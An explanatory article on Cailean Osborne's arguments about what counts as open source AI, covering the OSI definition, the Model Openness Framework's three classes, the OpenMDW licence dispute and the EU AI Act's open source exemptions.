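# Cailean Osborne on open-weight models and the definition of open source AI

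## Who is Cailean Osborne, and what does he think should be called open source AI?

Cailean Osborne is a social data scientist who studies open source AI, meaning the software, models and datasets that developers publish for other people to use and change. He is a senior researcher at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects. Many companies let anyone download their AI models and call them "open source", but withhold most of the code and data behind them. Osborne has publicly argued that these models should not be called open source, and he has worked on two attempts to define what should be.

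He came to the subject through government. He co-authored the UK's National AI Strategy as International Policy Lead at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and was a UK delegate in AI governance talks at the OECD and the Council of Europe, according to the OFA Symposium's speaker biography, *Cailean Osborne* (November 2025). He recalls in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that open source had no place in that strategy. He began the doctorate in October 2021 to find out why companies take part in open source AI and how their involvement affects it. The thesis consists of four studies. One looks at how rival firms collaborate on three AI software projects, and another at 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation. A third measures activity on Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing models, where 1% of the models account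 for 99% of the downloads. The fourth examines who funds scikit-learn, a machine-learning library to which Osborne contributes.

Osborne's employer has a stake in open source AI. The Linux Foundation (2026) describes its purpose as "enabling mass innovation through open source", and the OFA Symposium biography lists advocacy for openness in AI among his duties. He was already working there part-time during his doctorate, after a summer internship. In his thesis, he nonetheless warns that commercial agendas may crowd out public-interest projects, and he finds little sign that open models have levelled the industry. He still seems to be in the same post, as his Hugging Face profile, *Cailean Osborne*, gave the Linux Foundation and Oxford as his affiliations in June 2026.

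### What comes with a model, and what stays behind

A language model starts as an architecture, a plan of the network's layers and how they connect. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the text well. Producing the weights is the expensive part. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and the code for running the finished model can use it on their own machines and train it further on their own data.

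The weights do not show which texts the developer used, how it filtered them or what settings it chose. That information is in other parts of the release, if the developer publishes them: the training code, the data-processing code, the datasets, the evaluation results, the technical report and the model card (a short document about what the model is for and how it behaves). When Osborne looked for these parts in models whose makers called them open source, he mostly found the weights and a model card, and "if you're lucky" a paper.

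In software, "open source" has a settled meaning. The licence must let anyone use, study, modify and share the program (the four freedoms), and the source code must come with it, because a compiled program is very hard to read or change. Most of the disagreement over which AI models to call open source arises because a model has no single equivalent of source code.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whatever else the developer withholds. In the thesis, Osborne defines an open model as one whose architecture and weights are public under an open licence that permits use, study, modification and redistribution. A model with downloadable weights and a restrictive licence is therefore open-weight but not open. Open-washing means calling a model open or open source when its licence or missing parts do not justify the name.

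### Osborne's objection to the name

Osborne set out his position in the Open Source Initiative's interview *Cailean Osborne*. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the standard definition of open source software and was then drafting an equivalent for AI. The interview dates from 2024, since he discusses draft 0.0.8 of the AI definition, which cites a paper from March of that year, and the final version 1.0 came out in October.

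Osborne is "not a big fan" of the phrase "open source AI" when people mean open models or open-weight models. He says that open source has a specific definition and that what companies promote under the name deviates from it significantly. He gives two practical reasons why this is more than pedantry. A clear definition makes it easier to call out open-washing, and it is needed to properly apply the exemptions for open source AI in the EU's AI Act.

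Osborne still finds "open source AI" useful as an umbrella term for the communities whose work comes together in making open models: software developers, open data people and AI researchers. In the thesis, the term covers open source software, open models and open datasets. The full title of *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a paper he co-wrote, similarly uses "open source AI" for the field but "open" for language model projects.

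In the interview, Osborne thought that usage was improving, with fewer people saying "open source models" and more saying "open models", though he called this a subjective impression. But two years later, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) observed that people frequently equate open source models with open weights, and added that weights alone do not ensure transparency or reproducibility.

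### How the OSI wrote its definition

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source software requires the source code in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes. When the OSI turned to AI, nobody had a clear answer to what that form would be, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, so it set out to find one with volunteers from around the world. *The Open Source AI Definition Process*, also from the OSI, describes a call for volunteers in February 2024, public town halls every two weeks, and working groups that reviewed existing models. For a final version, the OSI wanted endorsements from at least five representatives of each of six stakeholder groups.

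Osborne was one of the volunteers. He had also co-written the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading model releases, and the working groups used its list of sixteen components as their checklist. He found the disagreements most interesting, such as the one over whether developers should publish training data or only document it.

Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which the Open Source Initiative released in October 2024, grants the four freedoms "for any purpose" and asks for three things:

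- The weights and other parameters, under terms that the OSI approves. The drafters wrote "terms" instead of "licences" because the legal status of weights is unsettled.
- The complete source code for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence. This includes the code that processed and filtered the data.
- "Data information": enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

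The OSAID requires AI developers to publish their training code, whereas software can be open source even if its author used a proprietary compiler. The OSI justified this requirement on the grounds that training is where the innovation takes place, according to ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*. The three requirements are the same whether the developer calls its product a system, a model or just weights, so a file of weights alone cannot qualify under any licence. The OSAID is therefore much stricter than Osborne's own standard for an "open model", which supports his advice to keep the two names separate.

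The volunteers tested the definition on real models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing parts, incompatible terms, or both. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results are not certificates and that it will review only legal documents, not individual systems. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argues that such a standard ultimately needs a compliance process for the systems themselves. It is hard to see how else anyone would settle whether a given account of the data is "sufficiently detailed".

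### The quarrel over training data

Osborne told the OSI that "perhaps we shouldn't be too dogmatic" about whether developers must release a model's training data to call it open source. He said that data obviously matters, but that the question is "much more complicated" than that. Companies withhold data to protect a competitive advantage, to comply with data protection law, and for fear of copyright suits. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, was also sued and had to remove Books3, a collection of books, from its public training dataset. Some communities have their own reasons for keeping control of their data. In New Zealand, the Kōrero Kaitiakitanga licence protects the interests of indigenous communities in their data.

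According to an article at All Things Open, EU law has exceptions that let developers train on copyrighted material but not redistribute it. Requiring developers to publish the dataset could push them into breaking the law, or limit open source AI to smaller datasets and shut it out of fields such as medicine.

These reasons are good except for competitive advantage, which is a preference rather than a legal or ethical constraint. A rule can allow for the constraints without allowing for that preference. Osborne writes in the thesis that nobody should bend open source principles in favour of commercial interests. Whether the OSI's compromise follows this principle depends on its wording, which has changed.

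Osborne backed the version in draft 0.0.8 as "a reasonable halfway house". In his summary, developers should give detailed information about the data if they can't release the dataset. The Open Source Initiative's published draft was less strict than that, because it listed all datasets as optional, including those a developer could release.

| Source | Data the developer could release | Data the developer cannot release |
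|---|---|---|
| Draft 0.0.8, Open Source Initiative | Describe it; release is optional | Describe it |
| Osborne's summary of the draft, Open Source Initiative | Release it (by implication) | Describe it in sufficient detail |
| Version 1.0, Open Source Initiative | Describe it completely; list public and purchasable data and where to get them | Describe it completely, including origin, selection, labelling and filtering |
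| Answers to questions on version 1.0, Open Source Initiative | Share it | Describe it in detail |

Version 1.0 requires a much fuller description of training data than the draft did, but its text still doesn't plainly require developers to publish the data. In its published answers, the OSI goes further, saying that open training data "must be shared" and that developers have to provide all data they can legally share. A company that kept a dataset secret purely for advantage could apparently meet the definition but not the OSI's explanation of it. What Osborne said he supported matches the explanation, rather than the definition's text.

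Critics who want more base their case on the freedom to study. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that studying a model involves understanding its training data or procedures, so "open source" has to describe the whole system, not only the weights. The OSAID meets this objection on procedures, because it requires the training code, but not on data. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports the wider complaint that without fully public data, nobody can fully reproduce a language model, and transparency and security suffer.

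The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies that training data is not source code. A model acquires its behaviour in training rather than from code written line by line, and even its makers struggle to repeat the process reliably. The important thing for open source is the ability to fork a system, or turn it into something of one's own. The volunteers who analysed existing models judged that the training and data-processing code mattered more for this than access to the data. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives some support to that judgement in the OSI's *Endorser organizations*, where he calls data processing the primary driver of model quality. In the OSI's example, a hospital could read a detailed description of another hospital's patient records and assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own records.

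This answer is fairly convincing for modification, because most people who modify a large model start from the weights and train a little further, which does not require the original data. Few could afford to retrain from scratch even if they had it. The answer is weaker for study, because someone who wants to know whether a particular book or set of exam questions was in the training data needs the data, or at least a list precise enough to reconstruct it. The OSI more or less concedes this when it says that open data provides the best way to study a system. Osborne makes a similar concession in the same interview when he complains that closed training data keeps would-be adopters from checking models properly. His compromise seems defensible, but it gives up part of the freedom to study a system so that open source AI can exist in places where the data cannot be shared.

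Other critics find the definition too demanding. Osborne says some in industry would prefer a more lenient version that lets them keep their "secret sauce". Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* predicted that the data rule would annoy developers, particularly Meta, that release models without disclosing what went into them. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), a legal commentary, calls the OSAID a "take it or leave it" approach because a model that meets nearly all of the requirements gets no more credit than one that meets none.

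Recent releases lend that complaint some support. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the OSI asks for. Meeting the OSI's definition is possible, since five models did so while it was being drafted, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. But the best-known developers have not moved towards meeting it.

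The OSI has not moved towards them either. At the end of November 2026 the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* still presented the October 2024 text as the stable version. The organisation has a new executive director, Duane O'Brien, who spoke on its behalf in the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026). It has also begun holding discussion meetings called Open Source AI Salons, which the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026) announces to members. In his thesis, five months after the release, Osborne predicted that version 1.0 would need further debate before it gained traction. He described its data rule as a compromise and reported the attacks from both sides, but did not say whether the final wording satisfied him. He is on record as supporting the draft, but his name is not on the OSI's list of endorsers.

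### Where Llama fits

Osborne's terms are clear enough in theory, and Meta's Llama models are a good test of them. The opening pages of the thesis list Llama and Mixtral among the "open foundation models" in the open source AI ecosystem (foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks). A footnote on the same page defines an open foundation model as one whose licence permits use, study, modification and redistribution.

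Llama 2's licence does not fit that definition comfortably. Osborne reports that it excludes companies with more than 700 million users, in effect Meta's main competitors, and prohibits a list of harmful uses. He cites two critics of the licence and disputes neither. Stefano Maffulli, who led the OSI at the time, said that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Alek Tarkowski of Open Future saw the restrictions as an attempt to build a moat around Llama.

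By Osborne's own definitions, Llama 2 is only an open-weight model. The thesis requires an open model to have an "open" licence, and its definition of open source AI, the category to which open models belong, says that the licences let *anyone* carry out the four activities *freely*. Llama 2's licence permits them for nearly everybody, but not everybody. That could satisfy the definition of an open model if it were read alone, since it says only that the licence must permit the four activities. Osborne nevertheless discusses Meta's releases as open models throughout the chapter on the industry, so the label is not a stray slip.

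Using "open source AI" as an umbrella term makes this problem worse. If the term includes open models, and open models include Llama, then Llama counts as open source AI, which is the usage Osborne objected to in the interview. His account of why Meta gives its weights away does not depend on the label. The label matters much more for legal purposes, because a licence that excludes some users may put a model outside an exemption written for open source.

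Osborne admires the BigScience project, in which more than a thousand volunteers from over 70 countries built the language model BLOOM with French public support. He holds the project up as an example of how to develop AI openly, with extensive documentation of where its data came from. BLOOM did not pass the OSI's strict review either, because of its legal terms. A licence can restrict the use of a model even when the model is thoroughly documented.

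## Is openness all or nothing, or a matter of degree?

In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) deal with cases like BLOOM, a well-documented model with a restrictive licence, by using "openness" only for licences and "completeness" for how much of their work the developers have released. They complain that "open" had become too vague. A developer who calls a model open might mean that it has an open licence, that anyone can download it, that it comes with extras such as datasets, or that its documentation is thorough.

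Osborne (2025), in *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, a talk at the Swedish research centre SciLifeLab, called openness a "binary property" of each artefact. An artefact is open if its licence lets people freely access, use, modify and share it, and otherwise it is not. He treated the completeness of a whole release as a matter of degree. The binary test comes from the open source movement, where a single essential component under the wrong licence stops a whole program from being open source. The concern with completeness comes from open science, which asks researchers to share their data and methods as well as their results.

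Osborne has not always kept to this vocabulary. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, which he signed with 22 others, places openness "on a spectrum" that depends on which components developers publish. In the terms of the Model Openness Framework (MOF), this is a spectrum of completeness. White and colleagues also depart from the vocabulary when they list classifying models "at increasing degrees of openness" among the MOF's benefits. The difference is mostly in wording, but it could mislead people about licences. Someone who thinks of openness as a spectrum might suppose that a restrictive licence makes a model slightly less open, but under the MOF it makes the model not open at all. Governments have noticed the confusion too. In June 2026 the G7's digital ministers called for shared language about AI openness, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

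### The three classes

The MOF sorts releases into three classes, with Class I the highest. Each class includes everything in the class below it, and a release gets the highest class for which it has every required artefact. White and colleagues preferred classes to a calculated score because classes show developers what to publish next.

| Class | Required artefacts | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
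| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use the model for any purpose, build products on it, fine-tune it, optimise it |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data | Understand the training process, check benchmark claims, make the model run more efficiently |
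| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, weights saved during training, and a research paper | Audit the model from end to end, explore the data, reproduce a similar model |

A data card is a short document that describes what a dataset contains, how it was collected and what it is for. Sample outputs, supporting software libraries and metadata are optional.

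Sources differ on the number of artefacts. *The MOF in a Nutshell*, from LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation branch that hosts the project, gives sixteen. White and colleagues give both sixteen and seventeen, because a list by class counts weights twice, with the final weights in Class III and the intermediate weights in Class I. Osborne's diagram in the talk has seventeen boxes because it shows weights once but adds the configuration file, a machine-readable list of what the release contains and under which licences. Every release needs this file, but it is not one of the sixteen artefacts.

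As an exception to the licence rule, White and colleagues accept training datasets under any licence, or none, even in Class I, the highest class. This is sensible, because a developer who trains on other people's writing usually has no right to relicense it. But it means a release can reach Class I with a dataset that is not open by the MOF's own definition. The paper is also inconsistent, since its limitations section describes an open data licence as a requirement. Osborne's slide of recommended licences gives an open data licence as the preferred choice for datasets and does not mention the exception.

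### Classifying a release

Suppose a developer publishes a language model's architecture, weights, model card, technical report and evaluation results under open licences, but no data card. The release has five of the six artefacts that Class III requires, but it doesn't qualify for any class. According to White and colleagues, a release missing a Class III artefact "cannot be considered open".

The developer can fix this fairly easily by writing a data card and publishing it under a licence such as CC BY, which requires only that people give credit. With the configuration file, that brings the release to Class III. To reach Class II, the developer also has to publish the evaluation data and release the training, inference and evaluation code under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). If the developer used a standard public benchmark, naming it and its version is enough.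 Class I also requires the training data, the code that cleaned it, the weights and log files from intermediate stages of training, and a research paper or a sufficiently detailed technical report.

Suppose the developer has published all of this, but the licence on the weights forbids military use. White and colleagues exclude any project whose licence adds restrictions or a list of acceptable uses, and call such releases "source-available". The release therefore has no class, and ranks below a Class III release with an unrestricted licence but a tenth of the documentation.

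The missing data card makes it harder to separate openness from completeness. Adding the card changed none of the licences on the other artefacts, but the release only counted as open under the MOF once the card was there. The MOF therefore requires a minimum of completeness before a release can be called open. Osborne's thesis is less strict, since its definition requires only a public architecture and weights under an open licence. By that definition, the release was already an open model without the data card.

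*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* reports that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, had a Class III rating that month. It says that DeepSeek released the weights and described its training methods but did not disclose the training data. The missing data rules out Class I. Class II would require the training code, not just a description of methods, so Class III seems to be the highest class R1 could receive. Whether R1 fully earned that rating depends on whether DeepSeek described its data well enough to count as a data card. Developers assess their own releases and other people can dispute the result, but no central authority decides.

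A release can be much more complete than R1. *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Osborne, 2025), a report on a forum held in Paris that May, notes that the American institute Ai2 released its OLMo 2 32B model with all the training code, data and documentation. That is close to Class I, which would also require the intermediate weights.

### One threshold or three classes

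The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) has a single threshold, which is somewhere between the MOF's Class II and Class I. Class III falls well short of it because it requires no training code. Class II requires the training code but still falls short, because the OSAID also requires the code that processed and filtered the data, which the MOF requires only for Class I. Class I goes beyond the OSAID by requiring the datasets themselves. A Class II release would roughly meet the OSAID's threshold if the developer added the data-processing code and a much fuller description of the data than a data card usually provides.

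However, the MOF also requires things that the OSAID does not, such as evaluation results, so the OSAID is not simply a fourth level on the same scale. A developer who published the weights, all the code and a complete account of the data, but no evaluation results, could meet the OSAID without qualifying for any MOF class.

One participant at the Paris forum called the OSAID and the MOF "highly complementary", because the MOF assesses which openly licensed artefacts are available and the OSAID provides a yes-or-no standard. Osborne doesn't name the speaker, because the forum met under the Chatham House rule, and he doesn't give his own view of the remark. It seems right. A yes-or-no standard suits someone deciding whether to call a model open source, but someone who wants to check a benchmark score needs the evaluation code and data, and they can't tell whether these are available just from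 knowing that the model meets the OSAID. Another participant pointed out that the freedoms to use and redistribute are easy to write into a definition, while the freedoms to study and modify are more complex. The MOF's classes help because they divide "study" into particular tasks and list what each task requires.

White and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the MOF with Irene Solaiman's 2023 gradient of release, which grades how much access outsiders have to an AI system. They illustrate the difference with BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-J, both of which the gradient classifies as open. Under the MOF, they would call GPT-J open because it has the Apache 2.0 licence, but BLOOM only source-available because its licence restricts use.

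Both answers are valid because they serve different purposes. A company building a product has to care about the licence, but a person who wants to misuse a model will probably ignore it and care only about getting the weights. A scale of access is therefore more useful for thinking about risk. White and colleagues explicitly leave AI safety, security and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) outside the MOF's scope, so a developer could earn a Class I badge for a dangerous model.

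A more awkward objection is that grades can make weak releases look better than they are. The MOF calls Class III "Open Model", and a company can qualify for it while keeping its training data, training code and filtering methods secret. The company can then advertise the model as "open" without mentioning the class, and even if it did, few people would guess that Class III is the lowest.

The MOF has some protection against this. Models with restrictive licences cannot qualify for Class III, which excludes both Llama 2 and BLOOM. The class is also called "open model" rather than "open source model", a distinction Osborne has asked people to respect. But White and colleagues rely on developers to be honest, and the only penalties they mention are community disputes and damage to a developer's reputation. The objection is a good reason to insist that people state the class whenever they use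 the label, but a weaker reason to give up the classes, because users can learn much more from a model's class than from the word "open".

### Finding a licence that fits the weights

The MOF makes openness depend entirely on licences, but many developers don't license their models properly. White and colleagues cite an earlier study by Osborne and others in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face Hub had no licence. They also describe developers who fine-tune a model that has a restrictive licence and then republish it under a permissive one, which they have no right to do.

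Developers who do choose an open licence often pick Apache 2.0 or MIT, both software licences. White and colleagues argue that these licences cover a model's architecture, which is code, but fit the weights badly, because weights are data. Most permissive licences do not refer directly to data or address the right to modify and redistribute weights, so in theory a developer could wait until a model was popular and then demand royalties. White and colleagues call this an untested "legal gray area". They still accept software licences for weights, but prefer an open data licence.

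There is also some doubt about whether copyright covers weights. Copyright usually protects human creative work, but a training program sets the weights. Osborne stated on one slide of his talk that weights "cannot be copyrighted or patented", though the appendix has the more cautious phrase "likely uncopyrightable", which is easier to defend. If weights have no copyright, people do not need a copyright licence to copy them, and the conditions in a licence may bind only those who have agreed to it as a contract. This would weaken restrictive licences as much as permissive ones.

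The Linux Foundation tried to solve these problems with OpenMDW, a permissive licence for AI models that it launched with the PyTorch Foundation in 2025. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to it, according to *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*. The licence is short, and its main terms are these:

- Users may do anything they like with the "Model Materials", meaning the model and whatever code, data and documentation the developer provides with it. The permission extends to copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights.
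- Anyone who redistributes the materials must include the licence and any notices of copyright or origin.
- The licence places no restrictions on what the model produces. Some other licences forbid people to train new models on a model's outputs.
- People accept the agreement by using the rights it grants. Osborne's appendix explains that the drafters included this because some of the materials may not be copyrightable.
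- Users are responsible for clearing any rights that other people have in the materials, so OpenMDW does not settle whether the developer trained the model lawfully.

OpenMDW covers only what a developer chooses to release, so it can make every artefact in a release open without making the release more complete.

It does, however, help with the MOF's complexity, a weakness Osborne concedes in his talk. Developers have to find a suitable licence for each artefact, keep licence files in different places, and submit the model to an online tool to generate the configuration file. Most users don't understand what the licences imply, and they may not notice if the licence on one artefact changes. Dolan (2026), writing in *For Approval* as the Linux Foundation's senior vice president for legal programmes, reports that academics who tried to adopt the MOF had asked for one licence to cover everything.

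Some confusion remains even with a single licence. The Chinese institute BAAI put OpenMDW in the licence file of its OpenSeek-Small-v1 model, but the model's metadata has at times named a different licence, according to cross (2026), in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*. The MOF's own rules also pose a problem. In his comparison of licences, Osborne marks OpenMDW as compatible with the MOF for every artefact, but his table of recommended licences calls for OSI-approved licences for code, and the OSI had not approved OpenMDW.

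The developers of BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion chose RAIL (Responsible AI Licences), which permit commercial use and modification but prohibit a list of harmful uses. According to Osborne's comparison, the OpenRAIL version also reserves the developer's right to restrict usage later. OpenMDW contains neither the prohibitions nor that right. Osborne groups OpenRAIL with Llama's licence as "proprietary/restrictive". The restrictions give developers some legal grounds for acting against misuse. Developers who choose OpenMDW give up those grounds, but their users do not have to work out whether a project is on a list of prohibited uses. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that unfamiliar, restrictive and unclearly drafted model licences create a legal risk that real open source licences do not.

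### Version 1.1 and the dispute over lawsuits

The Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence on 28 May 2026. The same day, NVIDIA announced that it would use the licence for future releases in four of its model families: Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron. A day later, the start-up Arcee AI announced that it was moving its entire Trinity family to the licence (Atkins, 2026, *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*).

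At the end of August, the OpenMDW licence's own website listed 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers, with 30 of the 48 from NVIDIA. The licence has clearly found users, but its spread depends heavily on one company. It is also still rare. Osborne said in his talk that people upload about 5,000 models to Hugging Face Hub every day, although that figure includes many copies and variants that the OpenMDW count leaves out.

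Version 1.1 made only one substantive change. Under version 1.0, someone who sued over patents in the model materials lost all their rights under the licence. Version 1.1 extended this to people who sued over copyright.

The change became controversial when Dolan submitted the licence to the OSI for approval on 13 August 2026. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, objected within the hour. He gave the example of an open source developer who believes that a model's output infringes the copyright in their code. If the developer sues, they lose the right to use both the model and any software that came with it. Fontana could think of no OSI-approved licence that worked this way. He added that the problem was worse because many open source developers already feel that AI companies have misappropriated their work.

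Dolan replied that the OSI had once approved a comparable clause in a licence from OCLC Research. In *For Approval*, another reviewer, Simon, argued that a licence cannot assure software freedom if it takes away the right to use a program when someone makes a copyright claim. By the end of August, the reviewers were arguing about whether "software freedom" was clear enough to serve as a test. In a message quoted in Dolan's last reply, McCoy Smith wrote that the OSI assesses AI licences against both its software definition and the OSAID.

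The all-or-nothing half of Osborne's answer requires someone to decide which licences count as open, and this case shows that experts can disagree even about a permissive licence. If the OSI, which maintains the open source definition, rejected version 1.1, the Linux Foundation would be promoting the licence as open despite that decision. Osborne recommended OpenMDW in September 2025, when it had no copyright clause.

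## What do the EU AI Act's open source exemptions require, and what does Osborne say about them?

Which licences count as open source also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act exempts developers of open source AI from some of its rules. The Act came into force in August 2024. It places duties on "providers", the people or organisations that develop an AI system or model and put it on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU.

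Osborne has explained the exemptions in two guides for developers. In April 2025, he wrote *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* for Linux Foundation Europe. That August, he published *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* with Gahntz, Kaffee and other researchers from the Linux Foundation, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Both guides mostly describe the law, and neither offers legal advice.

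### Five exemptions

The Act regulates AI systems, such as chatbots and spam filters, separately from the general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that developers build into them. A GPAI model can do a wide range of tasks and is roughly what researchers call a foundation model.

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to systems and models developed solely for scientific research and development, whatever their licence and whether or not they are published. Osborne and colleagues interpret this exemption generously, saying the Act adds no duties when a project is "primarily aimed" at releasing a model and its data as a scientific artefact. But the Act requires research to be the *sole* purpose, so a company that also built a product on its research model could not safely rely on the exemption.

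**AI systems (Article 2(12)).** The Act does not apply to open source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's list of prohibited practices, or carry transparency duties, as chatbots and image generators do. Osborne says the exemption therefore covers only systems with minimal or no risk, and calls it "not relevant" to them because they have no duties anyway. He is nearly right, but the Act originally required all providers to ensure that their staff understood AI, and the exemption seems to have lifted that duty.

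The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 2026, softened the duty to train staff and delayed some rules past the dates Osborne gave. He expected the rules for most high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. According to the legal information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delays are 16 and 12 months, which moves the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

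The Omnibus also prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and open source systems are not exempt. They cover systems intended to produce such material and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures. However, the European Union accepts that what is reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, and gives open source releases as an example.

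**Components (Article 25(4)).** If a company builds an open source data-cleaning library into a high-risk system for controlling a power grid, the library's developers do not have to give the company the written documentation that other suppliers would owe it. This exemption does not cover GPAI models, which have a separate one.

**Model documentation (Article 53(2)).** Providers of GPAI models must normally prepare two sets of documents. One is for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and covers the training process, test results, computing resources and energy use. The other is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. Providers of open source models can skip both. The Omnibus left this exemption unchanged, as the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows.

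**EU representative (Article 54(6)).** Providers based outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a GPAI model there, but open source providers are exempt.

### What open source developers still owe

Every provider of a GPAI model must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data a developer used or how the developer respected copyright.

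The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for GPAI models describes one way to meet the copyright duty. Under the code, developers who collect data from the web should obey machine-readable opt-outs, such as a site's robots.txt file, and avoid sites that the EU has listed for piracy. They should also take steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works, and give rightsholders someone to complain to.

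Providers must use the AI Office's template for the data summary. Osborne and colleagues explain that it requires full disclosure of public datasets, limited detail on licensed data and a general description of private datasets. Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* (2025) says the template "falls short of expectations in many respects". The template requires less than the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) does.

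The exemptions for GPAI models do not cover those with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of models in this class have to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, in addition to all the ordinary duties.

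The European Commission says that an open licence is not enough to exempt such a model. This follows from its reasons for the exemption, which are that open models help research and the economy, and that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already provided a good deal of transparency. That may be a reason to require less paperwork, but publishing a model's weights does not make the model less dangerous.

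### The three tests

A GPAI model without systemic risk has to pass three tests to qualify as open source under the Act:

- **The licence.** Anyone must be able to access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The licence can require credit, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. It can't limit the model to research or non-commercial use, or require large companies to get a separate licence.
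- **Public information.** The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities, its limitations and what someone needs to build it into a system.
- **No monetisation.** The developer can't charge for the model, make people buy support to use it, or offer it only on a website that charges or carries advertisements. Requiring users' personal data normally counts as monetisation too, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Optional paid support is fine.

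The European Commission says that a licence should have no restrictions on use beyond credit and sharing terms, but it allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and must not unfairly target particular groups of users.

Osborne and colleagues mention this allowance, but they also list "acceptable use restrictions" among the terms that disqualify a licence. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms do not include such restrictions. Whether an acceptable use policy disqualifies a licence therefore depends on what the policy prohibits. A licence that bans developing biological weapons would probably still qualify, but one that bans competing with the developer almost certainly would not.

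This makes the Act more lenient than the Model Openness Framework (MOF). A model whose licence forbids military use has no MOF class, but it might qualify for the Act's exemption. BLOOM's licence is harder to judge because it has a list of prohibited uses, and each would have to be proportionate.

### How the rules apply to particular models

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Suppose an American start-up trains a model with 7 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. The training takes about 4.2 × 10^23 operations. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language as a GPAI model if its training used more than 10^23 operations, so this model counts as one, but its compute is far below the threshold for systemic risk.

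The start-up's model qualifies for the exemption if it is released free under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, but not if the start-up forbids commercial use. Training a larger model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so no licence would exempt it.

| Duty | Permissive licence, 4.2 × 10^23 operations | Non-commercial licence, 4.2 × 10^23 operations | Permissive licence, 1.8 × 10^25 operations |
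|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required | Required |
| EU representative | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training data | Required | Required | Required |
| Systemic risk duties | Do not apply | Do not apply | Required |

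Osborne and colleagues cite Ai2's OLMo 2 as an exempt model and Meta's Llama 3 8B as a non-exempt one. Llama's licence does not count as open source under the Act because it has a clause about companies with more than 700 million users, a kind of restriction that the Commission rules out.

The developer of the largest model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold, which could be before training began. The developer could argue that the model was not among the most capable, but the extra duties would apply until the Commission agreed. Pointing to safety measures would not be enough to avoid them.

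Most people who work with open models fine-tune someone else's instead of training their own. The European Commission treats them as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the fine-tuning took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

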